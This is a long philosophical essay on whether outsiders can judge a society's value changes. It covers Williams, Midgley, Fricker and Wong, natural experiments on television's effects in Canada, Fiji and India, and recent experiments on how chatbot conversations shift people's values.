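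Herskovits himself welcomed colonised peoples' judgments of their rulers, and did not suggest that they should have kept quiet out of respect for European culture. He observed that they could see very clearly that their rulers professed equality but practised discrimination, and preached humility but arrogantly insisted on their own beliefs.

*Of Cannibals* (1580), by the French essayist Michel de Montaigne, contains a much earlier example. Three Brazilians visited Rouen when Charles IX was a boy, and someone asked what had struck them most. They were surprised that so many tall, bearded, armed men obeyed a child, and that starving beggars put up with the rich people at whose doors they sat instead of seizing them by the throat. The visitors had no power over France, and they had noticed two things that the French had presumably stopped noticing. But they had been there only a short time,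 and Montaigne complained that his interpreter was too stupid to follow his questions.

When the judges are weak, the argument from colonial harm loses most of its force. The rule of method still applies, because a weak outsider can misunderstand a practice as badly as a strong one. The claim about truth, if it is correct, applies to everyone, since having suffered at the hands of the powerful does not make a people's standards valid for others. The Brazilians would then have shown only that French inequality was wrong by Brazilian standards.

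The neighbouring country could also gain power over the exposed society. If it lent that society money on condition that schools there teach the old style of friendship, Herskovits's warning would apply to the neighbours in full, however little AI they used.

### Why the crude form refutes itself

The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1993), in *Interlude*, a short chapter that first appeared in 1972, described relativism as "the anthropologist's heresy". He was attacking its most popular version, which he called vulgar relativism and broke down into three propositions:

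1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. "Right for a given society" is to be understood in a functionalist sense, roughly as what helps that society to keep going.
3. Therefore it is wrong for people in one society to condemn, or interfere with, the values of another.

The third proposition contradicts the first. It is a claim about how people in every society should treat other societies, so "wrong" in it cannot mean "wrong for a given society", which is the only meaning the first proposition allows. Williams illustrates how people miss this with human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. To say that the practice was right for the Ashanti may mean only that it had a function in their society. But people easily go from there to saying that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right, and that outsiders had no business interfering.

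A relativist could try to repair the argument by making the last "wrong" relative too. The conclusion would then be that condemning other societies is wrong for ours, which on the functionalist reading is true only if condemning them damages our society. This makes the argument consistent, but it no longer protects other societies from condemnation in general. For example, a nation that lived by plunder and kept up its morale by despising its victims would be doing nothing wrong by this rule.

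Williams added that the doctrine had been popular with liberal British administrators in places such as West Africa where white men held no land. He thought that the doctrine, though muddled, might have done some good there, but that African nationalists might well deplore its tribalist and conservative implications. So some of the strong governed by a doctrine that also shielded the weak from them, and an official who respects local custom has to decide which customs count and which chiefs may speak for them.

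Williams's proof defeats a reply that the exposed society might well make to its critics. If one of its members tells the neighbours, "Every society has its own values, so you have no right to judge ours," he is applying a rule to them that does not come from their culture, and they can ask why it binds them. But he can easily say instead, "By our standards nothing has been lost." That claim is consistent and possibly true. It applies no rule to the neighbours, so the proof does not affect it.

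### Midgley's patient

In her 1981 essay *Trying Out One's New Sword*, Midgley attacks a related view that she calls moral isolationism. Isolationists hold that people can never understand another culture well enough to judge it, and they usually consider this attitude respectful. Midgley replies that nobody can respect what is entirely unintelligible to them, because respecting people requires knowing enough about them to form at least a tentative favourable judgment.

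Her best example came from a Guardian article in which an anthropologist described an Indigenous South American who had spent about two weeks in a Brazilian town for an operation that saved his life. Back in his village, he made some highly critical remarks about how white Brazilians lived, and the anthropologist called them "a damning indictment of Western civilization".

Midgley allows that the patient's remarks may have been justified. But she asks whether the barrier between cultures works both ways, and whether two weeks in old Japan would qualify a European to deliver a damning indictment of the samurai. People who welcome the patient's criticism but would dismiss the European's cannot be relying on a general rule that outsiders may not judge. Midgley thinks outsiders can deliver perfectly good indictments, though they usually need more than two weeks to make them damning, and that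 intelligent outsiders may even have some advantages over the locals.

The anthropologist's double standard has some justification. A European who condemned the patient's village could have given loggers or missionaries an excuse to enter it, whereas the patient's remarks could not harm Brazil. That is a good reason for Europeans to be more careful about what they say in public, but it does not improve the patient's knowledge of Brazil. After two weeks he could probably say a good deal about how a hospital treats a frightened stranger, but much less about Brazilian marriage or friendship.

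Midgley also asks whether the barrier blocks praise. Most isolationists want to admire other cultures, but admiration from someone who cannot understand a culture would be worthless. In the friendship case, if newspapers in the exposed society approvingly quote visitors who find its dinner parties wonderfully calm, they cannot then dismiss the neighbours' regrets by saying that foreigners are unable to judge.

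Her main historical example is a Japanese custom in which, as she describes it, a samurai tested a new sword by trying to slice a passing stranger in two with a single blow. If someone calls this brutal, she predicts, a defender will explain the ideals of discipline and devotion behind the custom rather than simply say that outsiders cannot judge it. He may add that the victims accepted the arrangement. He thereby assumes that a foreigner can understand the custom, and he appeals to standards the foreigner already holds. She points out that justifying such a killing by the victim's consent is a modern Western idea, which would have greatly surprised a samurai.

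The exposed society's most obvious defence, that 85 percent of its members approve, works only for people who think a way of life is good if those who live it are content. Many societies have judged friendship by what friends owe each other, and they would have found a survey of contentment irrelevant.

Midgley's argument is very strong against the claim that cultures cannot understand each other, but less effective against a relativist about truth, who can agree that the neighbours understand the exposed society perfectly well. Midgley says that people who accept something as a serious moral truth about one culture must also apply it to others where circumstances allow, but a relativist would deny this.

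### Real and notional confrontations

Williams defended a limited form of relativism, the relativism of distance, first in a paper of the mid-1970s and then in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). It depends on whether a way of life is a "real option" for the people considering it. A way of life is a real option if a group of them could adopt it, live inside it in their actual historical circumstances, keep their hold on reality without extensive self-deception, and make sense of the change afterwards. A society's confrontation with another outlook is real if that outlook is a real option for it, and notional otherwise. Williams thought the lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai were not real options for modern people, because "there is no way of living them".

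Williams thought that people can apply words such as good, bad, right and wrong to another outlook in a real confrontation, but that in a notional one such judgments lose their point and people need not make them. He joked about someone imagining himself as Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of its injustices. But he allowed that people could judge the justice of institutions in quite remote societies, partly because they can do so without asking whether anyone was to blame.

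This view does not protect the exposed society from its neighbours' judgement. Williams wrote that "today all confrontations between cultures must be real confrontations", though he qualified this for a few surviving traditional societies. He said that ordinary relativism always comes too early or too late. Before two societies meet, neither needs a rule about how to regard the other. Once they have met, they have to work out how to live together, and there is already a new "we" to negotiate. In the *Seminar with Bernard Williams* (1998), held in Leuven, he described the "us" for whom an ethical answer must hold as everyone who can meaningfully take part in the reflection. People in the neighbouring country, who share a border, a similar language and many family ties with the exposed society, can surely take part in a discussion of friendship.

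Williams's theory has a stranger consequence for the society's own past: a change can become harder to call a loss simply by going on for long enough. After twenty years, the old kind of friendship is still a real option, since a group of members could take it up again without pretending to live in an earlier time. After two hundred years of further drift, it might not be. The confrontation with the past would then be notional, and people would have no reason to ask whether their ancestors' friendships had been better than theirs.

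Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, argues that Williams's test rules out judging more societies than he intended, including contemporary ones. She thinks a group of Western liberals could not authentically adopt the moral outlook of a Yemeni village at home, and that the attempt would be "Reality TV minus the TV". That confrontation is notional by Williams's definition, although he insists that contemporary cultures can judge each other. The test also rules out judging almost all past societies. Modern people could no more deny women the vote and feel shame at showing an ankle than they could live as samurai, yet Williams never claimed that they cannot judge the Victorians.

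Fricker's deeper objection is that the possibility of conversion seems irrelevant. A historian who understands what a practice meant to the people involved can think it cruel, even if she could never have joined them. Williams himself allowed that people who have never practised human sacrifice can recognise it in another culture as the deliberate killing of a captive, and be horrified without misunderstanding it. Fricker sees no reason they could not apply their concepts to the distant past in the same way.

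Fricker suspects that Williams was really uneasy about blame, and she proposes a narrower relativism that applies only to blame. Her example is a schoolmaster who caned boys a few decades ago, took no pleasure in it, and sincerely thought it was good for them, as most people then did. Fricker holds that he acted wrongly but that it would be inappropriate to blame him, because ordinary moral thinking at the time did not include the idea that caning is an assault on a child. If he had carried on complacently while others around him were starting to object, she would call him disappointing. She notes that moral thinking does not always improve over time, and that people can also be disappointing when they take up a worse way of thinking too readily.

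This fits value drift well. A twenty-year-old in the exposed society who has never had a friend who argued with her is not to blame for not missing one. Her uncle might be a disappointment, because he had three such friends and muted them within a month, though his sister begged him not to.

Fricker later gave Williams a more sympathetic reading in *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on his philosophy. She now thinks his theory depends very little on conversion, and more on whether people could have a real or imagined conversation with the other culture that might help them adjust their own values. This explains why Williams exempted the present. Contemporary societies that have to deal with each other are already in such a conversation, even if neither could ever adopt the other's way of life. The exposed society might be reluctant to take part, though, since it no longer likes talking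 with people who disagree.

Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams against the 2010 criticisms with a new interpretation of what he meant by an "outlook". Gray argues that the relativism of distance can still permit assessment of contemporary and recent societies without extending it to more remote ones. Even if Gray is right, someone could still wonder why assessment should stop at that point and not a century earlier or later. The dispute matters for how people may judge the Bronze Age, but it makes almost no difference to judgments by neighbouring societies, because Williams, Fricker and Gray all allow contemporary societies to judge one another.

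### Whose culture it is

The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams disputes the idea that a society has one set of values, which both sides have so far seemed to assume. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), which Fricker discusses at length, she doubts that cultures have ever been the integrated, self-contained systems that relativists tend to imagine. Even traditional societies leave some room for criticism of their own customs. Anyone who says that sword-testing was acceptable in medieval Japan is assuming that the people on the roads agreed, and it is hard to believe that they did.

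Fricker also quotes the philosopher Neil Levy, who observes that this kind of relativism favors the strong over the weak, since it lets the samurai decide what counts as morality for everyone. Herskovits had hoped relativism would protect the weak. It may do both, because a doctrine that protects a weak society from foreign powers may also protect its chiefs from their own subjects. Fricker adds that few people are tempted to respect the "moral culture" of the Sicilian mafia, which its victims supposedly share. The samurai may seem different mainly because they are distant and picturesque.

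The exposed society's values are not uniform either. If its culture is whatever the 85 percent approve of, then the other 15 percent are wrong about friendship by definition and would become right as soon as enough people joined them, which is a strange account of what the two groups are arguing about. If its culture also includes the dissenters, the old proverbs and what people say at funerals, then the neighbours' opinion may not be foreign to it, because a minority inside the country may already share that opinion.

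Midgley made a similar point about Britain, whose culture she described as a jungle of Greek, Jewish, Roman, Norse, Celtic and other influences. Two neighbouring countries with a similar language and history probably share much of their moral vocabulary. The more they share, the less sense it makes to say that one is imposing an alien standard on the other. The neighbour is also less likely to notice something that the exposed society could not have noticed for itself.

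### A relativism that allows outside criticism

The American philosopher David Wong has developed a relativism that survives many of these objections. In *Natural Moralities* (2006) he argues that there is more than one adequate morality but that not every morality is adequate. Moralities exist to help people live and work together, and human nature limits the ways in which they can do so. As Fricker summarises his conditions, an adequate morality has to:

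- restrain and shape people's motives enough to make cooperation possible
- include some norm of reciprocity, the return of good for good
- balance concern for oneself with concern for others
- be justifiable to the people who live under it, including the worst off, without relying on falsehoods
- include what Wong calls accommodation, a commitment to constructive and noncoercive relations with people whose ethical beliefs conflict with one's own

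Wong holds that, beyond these limits, people should be judged by the values of their own culture. Outsiders can therefore criticise a society for failing one of the conditions, but not merely for ranking loyalty below ease.

Fricker tests Wong's view with nineteenth-century Britain, where women could not vote. Since men and women cooperated well under this arrangement, a critic would have to object that it could not be justified to the women. Fricker points out that requiring such justification is strongly liberal and does not follow from the need to cooperate, so Wong would have to defend the requirement separately. A relativist from a strictly hierarchical society might reject it as one more local value.

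Friendship between people who disagree is one of the ordinary ways of practising accommodation. If such friendships disappear and nothing replaces them, people may become worse at dealing with opponents, which on Wong's account would be a fault in any society. The neighbours could then call the change a loss without appealing to their own customs, but they would have to show that accommodation had declined. People who avoid arguments at dinner may still negotiate sensibly at work, accept election results and settle boundary disputes without lawyers. If they do all this as well as before, the neighbours have no grounds for complaint under Wong's conditions.

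Wong's ban on falsehoods might also matter. Suppose many people dropped old friends because their feeds kept showing them the angriest thing each friend had written that month. They would have acted on a false picture of those friends, and a justification of the new customs that relied on that picture would fail his test. An outsider could show this by comparing what people believed about their former friends with what those friends thought.

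### Whose standard makes a change a loss

These replies don't answer the relativist's best remaining objection, that a change is a loss only by some standard, and the old society, the exposed society and the neighbours may each have a different one. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman compares morality to motion. A cup on a table in a moving train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform, and there is no further fact about whether it is really moving. Harman thinks moral judgments are likewise relative to frameworks of values, none of which is objectively privileged.

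Suppose that, in the friendship case, the old society's standard was that friends owed each other loyalty and had to put up with quarrels, while the exposed society thinks a friendship is worth having for as long as both people enjoy it. The neighbours might have had a civil war within living memory and value these friendships because they keep political opponents on speaking terms.

| What happened | By the old society's standard | By the exposed society's standard | By the neighbours' standard |
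|---|---|---|---|
| Two men who argued about politics every week for thirty years stop meeting, and neither minds | Loss | No loss | Loss |
| A woman stops seeing an old friend who shares her politics but mocks her at every dinner | Loss | No loss | No loss |
| A man stops seeing all his friends, on both sides of politics, and finds that he is miserable | Loss | Loss | Loss |

The neighbours agree with the old society about the two men, but for a different reason. If the men joined a choir that kept them on good terms with other opponents, the neighbours would be satisfied, while the old society would still say that each had abandoned his friend. So the neighbours don't hold the old society's values, even if their survey answers suggest they do. The neighbours and the old society disagree about the woman, so anyone who consulted the neighbours to learn what the exposed society used to value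 would get her case wrong.

The relativist's point makes no difference in the miserable man's case, because all three standards give the same result. How much it matters overall depends on how many ended friendships resemble his, which researchers could find out. If half did, the neighbours, the dissenters and most of the 85 percent could agree about those cases without settling any philosophical dispute.

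The American philosopher Stephen Darwall identified a weakness in Harman's comparison. Nobody is committed to the platform as a point of view, and a passenger can switch to the carriage without giving anything up. But people who value loyalty think that abandoning a friend is simply wrong, not just wrong relative to their values. They can also question and revise their own standards. This shows that holding a moral standard is different from occupying a position in space, though not that any of the three standards is correct.

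The neighbours can still make conditional judgments, such as "You have lost something by your grandparents' standard, though not by your own." A statement like this is true or false, and a relativist can accept it. It may also be news to people who have forgotten their grandparents' standard. The probabilities in the earlier calculation make sense for these judgments.

The relativist's point gives the exposed society only limited support. If the neighbours' verdict holds only by the neighbours' standard, then the approval of the 85 percent also holds only by their own standard, and it is not evidence that the change was an improvement in any further sense. A relativist who uses the argument against foreigners but then treats the local survey as decisive is privileging one standard.

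A society cannot choose between the old and new standards by asking whether the change was a loss, because it was a loss by the old standard and an improvement by the new one. But people can ask why the old standard disappeared. Suppose the exposed society gave up its ideal of loyalty after noticing that wives had spent decades cooking for their husbands' quarrelsome friends and calming them down. The old society could have understood that reason, since it presumably also thought that people should not live at each other's expense. It would have given much less weight to the reason that other company had become easier to find.

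Nobody can put these reasons to the society of twenty years ago. Most of the neighbours, however, still think that ending such a friendship needs a reason, even if they value it for a slightly different purpose. If the story of the wives persuades many of them, that is some evidence that the exposed society learned something rather than merely changing its tastes. If no reason it offers persuades them, they may be stubborn or give too much weight to the civil war, or the exposed society may have had no reason that its own members would have accepted beforehand.

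## What happened when new media reached unexposed communities

Before people can argue about whether a change was a loss, they need to know that it happened and what caused it. Less-exposed communities can help by serving as comparison groups. Television reached some places years later than others, and researchers used the delay to measure how television affected people who had just received it.

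### How the comparison works

The subtraction used earlier for the friendship case works for any new medium, as long as researchers survey both places before it arrives in one of them and again afterwards:

effect = (change where the medium arrived) − (change where it did not)

Economists call this method "difference in differences". In the friendship case, the calculation was 65 − 10 = 55 points. A constant difference between the two countries doesn't affect the result, because it appears in both surveys and cancels out. If the neighbours had always been 5 points keener on arguing, the answer would still be 55.

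The assumption that both places would otherwise have changed by the same amount can easily fail. Suppose the exposed society's cities were growing much faster than its neighbour's, and that this alone would have lowered the figure by 25 points. AI curation would then account for 40 points, not 55. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, because they can't observe the exposed society without AI, but they can check older surveys. If attitudes in the two countries changed in parallel for ten years before AI curation began, they might well have continued to do so. If the gap between them was already widening, researchers who still subtract one country's change from the other's will attribute to AI a trend that began before it.

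Second-hand exposure can also distort the estimate. Suppose the neighbours receive a tenth of the effect through relatives and shared news sites. The true effect on the exposed society is then about 61 points (55 / 0.9), and AI curation caused about 6 of the 10 points by which the neighbours changed. If both countries received the full effect, the subtraction would give zero, no matter how much AI had changed them.

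A medium's effects are easier to measure when an accident unrelated to residents' attitudes, such as mountains blocking a television signal, determines who gets it first. By contrast, a village that buys a satellite dish because its young people are restless may differ from the next village in ways that affect the result.

### Notel

Mountains kept television out of one small town in British Columbia until 1973. A team led by the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams called the town Notel and published its findings in the 1986 book *The Impact of Television*. The researchers arrived just before broadcasting began, as McMillen's comic *The Town Without Television* recounts. According to Preston's review of the book (1987), they did most of their studies twice, starting about six months before television arrived.

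Researchers compared Notel with a town that received one Canadian channel and another that received several channels, including American ones. According to the student site Get Revising, their measures included children's aggression in the playground and classroom, IQ, reading, creativity, and how townspeople spent their free time.

After television came, Notel's children did worse on a test of creativity. A sceptic on the parenting site Taking Children Seriously objects that the three towns cannot have started with identical people, but the method only requires that the towns would have changed alike without television. The sceptic's other objection, that the experiment was probably not double-blind, is stronger, because an observer who expects television to make children violent may count more shoves in the playground once it has arrived. Written tests are less open to this bias, because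 the person marking them need not know which town they came from.

A more serious weakness is that television arrived in only one of the towns. If Notel had lost its best teacher at about the same time, the researchers could easily have mistaken the results for an effect of television. Testing more of Notel's children would not have helped, since they would all have lost the same teacher.

### Television and eating in Fiji

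Nadroga, a province of Fiji, had no television until mid-1995. Fijians traditionally admired sturdy bodies and hearty appetites, and families worried when somebody lost weight. By the mid-1990s, only one case of anorexia had been reported in the country. Within a month of television's arrival, Anne Becker and her colleagues surveyed 63 ethnic Fijian girls at two secondary schools. In 1998 they surveyed 65 girls in the same school years at the same schools. Both groups had an average age of about 17 and almost the same average weight for their height.

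Eight girls (12.7%) in the 1995 group had a high score on a standard questionnaire about disordered eating, compared with 19 (29.2%) in the 1998 group. None of the 1995 group had made themselves vomit to control their weight, but seven (11.3%) of the 1998 group had. These increases come from small groups. Binge eating did not increase. In the 1998 group, 74% felt "too big or fat" at least some of the time and 69% had dieted. The team had not asked about dieting in 1995 because earlier fieldwork suggested it was rare.

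Becker's team did not survey a province that television had yet to reach, so it could not tell whether some of the increase would have happened without television. Fiji was moving from subsistence farming to paid work, and Becker describes those three years as a time of rapid social and economic change. Girls had also seen Western films, videos and magazines before 1995.

Interviews with 30 of the girls partly make up for this. Of them, 77% said television had influenced how they saw their bodies. One girl said she had been trying to lose weight since a series about Xena, a warrior heroine, began, because she could not do what Xena did when she was bigger. These accounts are fairly direct evidence that television was a cause, although people can be wrong about where their wishes come from, and the team chose the 30 to cover a range of eating and viewing habits.

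The researchers could not simply compare girls who watched television with girls who did not, because almost everybody in both surveys watched some, often at a neighbour's house. Society for Science's *The media's dangerous influence on body image* reports that the team surveyed more than 500 schoolgirls in 2007 and found that those without direct exposure to Western media could still be affected if their friends had been exposed. A comparison with girls who did not watch television would therefore have underestimated its effect. To measure an influence that spreads through friends, researchers need to compare communities with few friendships between them.

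### Cable television and wife-beating in India

Jensen and Oster's *The Power of TV* (2009) used a survey of 2,700 households in 180 Indian villages, conducted from 2001 to 2003. Cable television first reached 21 of the villages in 2002 or 2003, while 91 had it throughout the survey and 68 never did. Interviewers returned to the same people each year, so Jensen and Oster could check whether women's answers changed more in the 21 villages than elsewhere. They also accounted for income and for trends that began before cable arrived.

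"The Power of TV: Cable Television and Women's Status in India" found that cable made women less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Women also reported more say over matters such as household purchases and going to the market.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis with the original data and code and reproduced most of it. The survey had asked about six situations in which a husband might beat his wife, and they estimated the effect of cable on the answers for each situation.

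| Situation | Change in the share of women who found a beating acceptable |
|---|---|
| He suspects her of being unfaithful | +1.3 points |
| She misuses household money or spends it on herself | −5.4 points |
| She shows disrespect | −2.8 points |
| She leaves home without telling him | +1.6 points |
| She neglects the children | −3.6 points |
| She cooks badly | −7.1 points |

Only the falls for money, neglect and cooking are clearly larger than chance would explain. Together, the six changes add up to a fall of about 16 points, which means cable reduced the number of situations in which women accepted beating by about one for every six women. Cable seems to have persuaded some women to reject particular reasons for beating, such as bad cooking, but the share who rejected it in all six situations did not change.

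Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found that Jensen and Oster had misdescribed the question about money as being about a wife whose parents failed to provide the expected jewellery. The survey team had dropped that question after an alleged dowry murder was in the news, and asked about misused household money instead. In Tamil Nadu, about 80% of women thought a beating was acceptable for misusing money, while only 3.1% had thought so for missing jewellery or money from the wife's parents in an earlier national survey. Without this question, the overall effect falls by about a third and is only marginally significant.

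The effect was also close to zero for women with no schooling, who made up 53.8% of the women surveyed. With only 21 villages, some of the significant results may be false positives. Attitudes also changed in the same year that cable arrived, which Iversen and Palmer-Jones find suspiciously fast. They suggest that something else may have changed in those villages at the same time. A new road is one possibility.

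About a third of the women surveyed in the comparison villages, which had no cable, already watched television at least once a week, so the study measured the effect of getting more channels rather than of getting television. In the cable villages, 38% of women who had neither schooling nor a set at home watched every week, presumably with neighbours.

National survey data from India in 1998–99 and 2005–06 also suggest that regular use of television and radio made women slightly less likely to accept domestic violence, by about as much as three more years of education. Television quite likely lowered acceptance of wife-beating in India, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

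### Experiments with AI

Several experiments on AI assign individuals at random instead of comparing places. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers don't have to assume that two towns would otherwise have changed in the same way.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether talking with an AI model changes what people care about. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas. In one, a 23-year-old paid half the family's rent and did most of the caring for a sibling with a learning disability, but had just signed a lease on a home two hours away. After each dilemma, the participants wrote their advice and answered a questionnaire about their own values.

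The first and third rounds involved no AI. In the second round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice, while the other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers instructed the models to help people think and never to argue for a value or recommend a decision.

The main outcome was a "personal focus" score, the importance people give to success, pleasure and independence minus the importance they give to security, tradition and the welfare of others. At the start, all the groups gave slightly more importance to the second set of values. After the conversations, the score rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, relative to the group that only read a text. The questionnaire used a six-point scale, and these shifts equal 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about as much as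 in experiments designed to change people's values. Most of the shift came from people giving more weight to their own success and influence, while their ratings of concern for others hardly changed.

By the third round the shift had almost disappeared, with differences from the comparison group of between −0.06 and +0.08 points. About two thirds of the gap closed because people who had talked to an AI moved back. The other third closed because the comparison group was slowly becoming more personally focused too, perhaps from repeatedly answering the same kind of questions. The effect faded within a session that typically took 29 minutes.

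The direction of the shift may matter more than its size. Models from three competing companies moved people in almost the same direction, and how much participants liked a model did not predict how far they moved. Two people who use rival products may therefore be less independent of each other than they think. But the conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the text, and Rahman and colleagues cannot tell how much of the shift came from the extra thinking time.

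In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (about 1 percentage point), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations (21 points).

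This is good evidence that a chatbot can't quickly and secretly change people's minds on a political question. Other research suggests that chatbots have little political influence unless someone directs them. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for a side were persuasive, but the same models had no detectable effect when they answered in their usual way.

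Effects too small to notice in eight weeks could still cause value drift if they last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Suppose a chatbot moves opinion by half a point a month, about the rate in the eight-week experiment, and 40% of each month's shift remains a month later. If the remainder keeps shrinking at the same rate, the total can never exceed 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.8 points. But if that 40% is permanent, the total after twenty years is 240 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 48 points. A one-month follow-up cannot distinguish between these cases.

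Both experiments also gave AI to the comparison group, as a fixed text in one and an ordinary chatbot in the other, so comparing the groups cancels out any influence that AI has on everyone who uses it. An experiment on scattered individuals also misses what happens when all of someone's friends change together. If one woman in the exposed society gets an AI companion, her friends will still expect her to turn up and argue, but nobody will expect that if they all get one.

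In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that AI systems recently out-argued champion debaters and professional canvassers in a study, but sees no evidence of such persuasion in ordinary life. This lack of evidence is a fair challenge to people who expect AI to swing elections, but it is weaker evidence against slow drift, which would be hard to see without a less-exposed community for comparison.

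Such a study of AI would have to compare places, as the Indian one did, and could use unplanned differences in access. Italians lost ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority, but that is far too short for friendships to change, and people could get round the block. Differences between languages may offer a better opportunity. If chatbots become fluent in one small language several years before another, researchers could survey both groups of speakers before and after, as long as few of them already use chatbots in English.

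### When a change counts as a loss

Even a perfect comparison cannot show that a change was a loss, because that takes a further premise about what is better or worse.

Suppose that cable did make Indian women less willing to accept beatings. An elder in a village without cable might hear about this from relatives in a village that has it, and call it a loss because wives there no longer defer to their husbands. He speaks the same language, has been to weddings in both villages, and did not get his opinions from cable, so he has much of the knowledge and independence that an outside judge needs. He is also right that attitudes have changed and right about the cause, but nearly every reader will still think the change was an improvement.

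The elder and the reader agree about the facts, but he thinks a husband's authority matters more than his wife's safety, and the reader thinks the opposite. No survey of villages can settle which premise is right. Surveying the women in his village instead might not change the verdict, since many of them have also learned to accept beatings, much as the Bengali widows in Sen's example had learned to accept poor health.

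The elder might reply that the women in the other village approve of the change only because television taught them to. He may be right, and if so, their approval is weak evidence that the change is good. But the women in his village were brought up to accept beatings, so their approval of the old custom is no better evidence. The case against wife-beating has to rest on what it does to women. The Indian survey cannot show how far cable reduced that harm, because it measured what women thought of beatings, not how often their husbands beat them.

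It is easier to agree on a premise in the Fijian case. The London psychiatrist Crisp (2002) titled a commentary on the study *A tale of corruption*. "Corruption" is a harsh word, but few people in London or Nadroga would call it good for schoolgirls to make themselves vomit. Other changes there are more open to dispute. In the interviews, 30% of the girls described television characters as models for their working lives, and some spoke of no longer following their parents' expectations. A grandmother might well call that a loss too, but the girls would probably disagree.

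The shift towards personal focus in the AI experiment is harder still to judge, even if it lasted. Someone who had just talked to a chatbot might be more willing to tell the 23-year-old to move out. Whether that would be worse advice depends on how much he owes his family and what would happen to his sibling if he left.

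## Who speaks for the outsiders

Unlike the imaginary elder in the village without cable, real outsiders usually reach a society through one of its own members, who has chosen, translated, edited or invented their words. The patient in Midgley's essay, for instance, reached British readers through an anthropologist, who also supplied the phrase about a damning indictment. People in a drifting society may therefore mistake a fellow member's opinion for a foreign one.

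### Brazilians in Rouen and Persians in Paris

Montaigne's essay on cannibals presents the Brazilians' visit to Rouen as a real event. The visitors gave three answers about what had struck them in France, but Montaigne admits that he had forgotten the third. He wrote the essay about sixteen years after the visit, and the two answers he remembered, about the boy king and the beggars, may have become sharper by then. He also talked for a long time with one of the visitors, a captain, whose answers were much plainer and closer to what one would expect to get through a bad interpreter. The captain said that his rank entitled him to lead his men to war, and that in peacetime the villages he visited cleared paths for him through the woods.

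Montaigne relied for his account of life in Brazil on a man in his household who had lived there for ten or twelve years, and whom he thought too simple to make things up. Montaigne himself was less restrained, writing that the Brazilians had never heard the words for lying, envy or treachery, although he also reported that they were always at war.

In Montesquieu's *Lettres persanes* (1721), the outsiders are plainly invented. The book consists mostly of letters supposedly written by two Persians, Usbek and Rica, travelling in France. Montesquieu published it anonymously and posed as the translator, a convention readers understood. The disguise let him mock the last years of Louis XIV and the financial crash soon afterwards. But he made Usbek a flawed judge, who recognises despotism in France while eunuchs guard his wives at home. The last letter comes from one of those wives, Roxane, who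 has taken poison and tells him that her mind was always free.

Writers could also attach a real visitor's name to somebody else's words. Richardson, in *The Indigenous Critique* (2023), gives the example of Tomochichi, the elderly leader of a Yamacraw delegation that visited London in 1734. In 1758 the novelist John Cleland made him the young hero of a play, who tells the British they are slaves to their possessions. Cleland had adapted an English play of 1738, itself an adaptation of a French comedy from 1721, thirteen years before Tomochichi's visit.

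An invented critic can still make a good argument. Starving beggars at a rich man's door are a reason for complaint, whoever points them out. But a society that consults outsiders wants testimony as well as arguments, and an invented critic's testimony is worthless because nobody gave it.

### How much of Adario was Kandiaronk

The Baron de Lahontan's Adario is harder to classify. Lahontan went to Canada as a soldier in 1683 and learned two Indigenous languages. He later deserted and ended up poor in Amsterdam. In 1703 he published dialogues with Adario, a member of the Wendat people, whom the French called Huron. Adario argues against Christianity, punishment and private property, and calls money "the devil of demons". Lahontan probably modelled him at least partly on Kandiaronk, a Wendat leader who was famous for his eloquence and died in 1701, before the book was published.

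In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow treat Adario's arguments as essentially Kandiaronk's. They credit Indigenous critics like him with prompting much of the Enlightenment debate about freedom and equality. Graeber sets out the evidence in *The Wisdom of Kandiaronk*. Lahontan said he had worked from notes of his conversations with Kandiaronk, and the French governor, Frontenac, often had Kandiaronk to dinner so that the governor's officers could enjoy his replies. Graeber accepts that Lahontan embellished the text but thinks the basic arguments were Kandiaronk's.

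David Bell, a historian of France, rejects this in *A Flawed History of Humanity* (2021). Lahontan's remark about his notes comes from the preface to the dialogues, and writers of the time routinely used prefaces to pass off fiction as fact, as Swift did in *Gulliver's Travels*. Adario's religion sounds like European deism, and his views on marriage echo those of French writers. Bell quotes the scholar John Steckley, who thought some phrases might be Kandiaronk's but that Adario spoke with "Lahontan's jaded intellectual accent".

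Adario has also been to France, where he has seen Parisians spend two hours getting dressed. Graeber argues that Kandiaronk probably went too, since the Wendat sent an ambassador to Louis XIV in 1691 and Kandiaronk's office made him the obvious choice. In Commonplace's *As Deep as it is Vast*, the literary scholar Gordon Sayre replies that there is no evidence of such a voyage. Sayre also noticed that Graeber changed the speaker's name to Kandiaronk in his quotations, although Lahontan and Barbara Alice Mann, whose modernised translation Graeber used, both called him Adario.

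Graeber's best evidence comes from missionaries, who had little reason to make Indigenous critics look good. Father Pierre Biard complained that the Mi'kmaq thought themselves better than the French, whom they called envious, greedy and thieving. The friar Gabriel Sagard recorded that the Wendat blamed the French severely for having so many hungry beggars. The Jesuit Paul Le Jeune wrote that the Montagnais had reproached him a hundred times because the French feared their captains. These reports make it very likely that Indigenous people criticised French greed and obedience much as Adario does. They do not show which of Adario's sentences Kandiaronk spoke, and they give little support to the passages that sound like deism.

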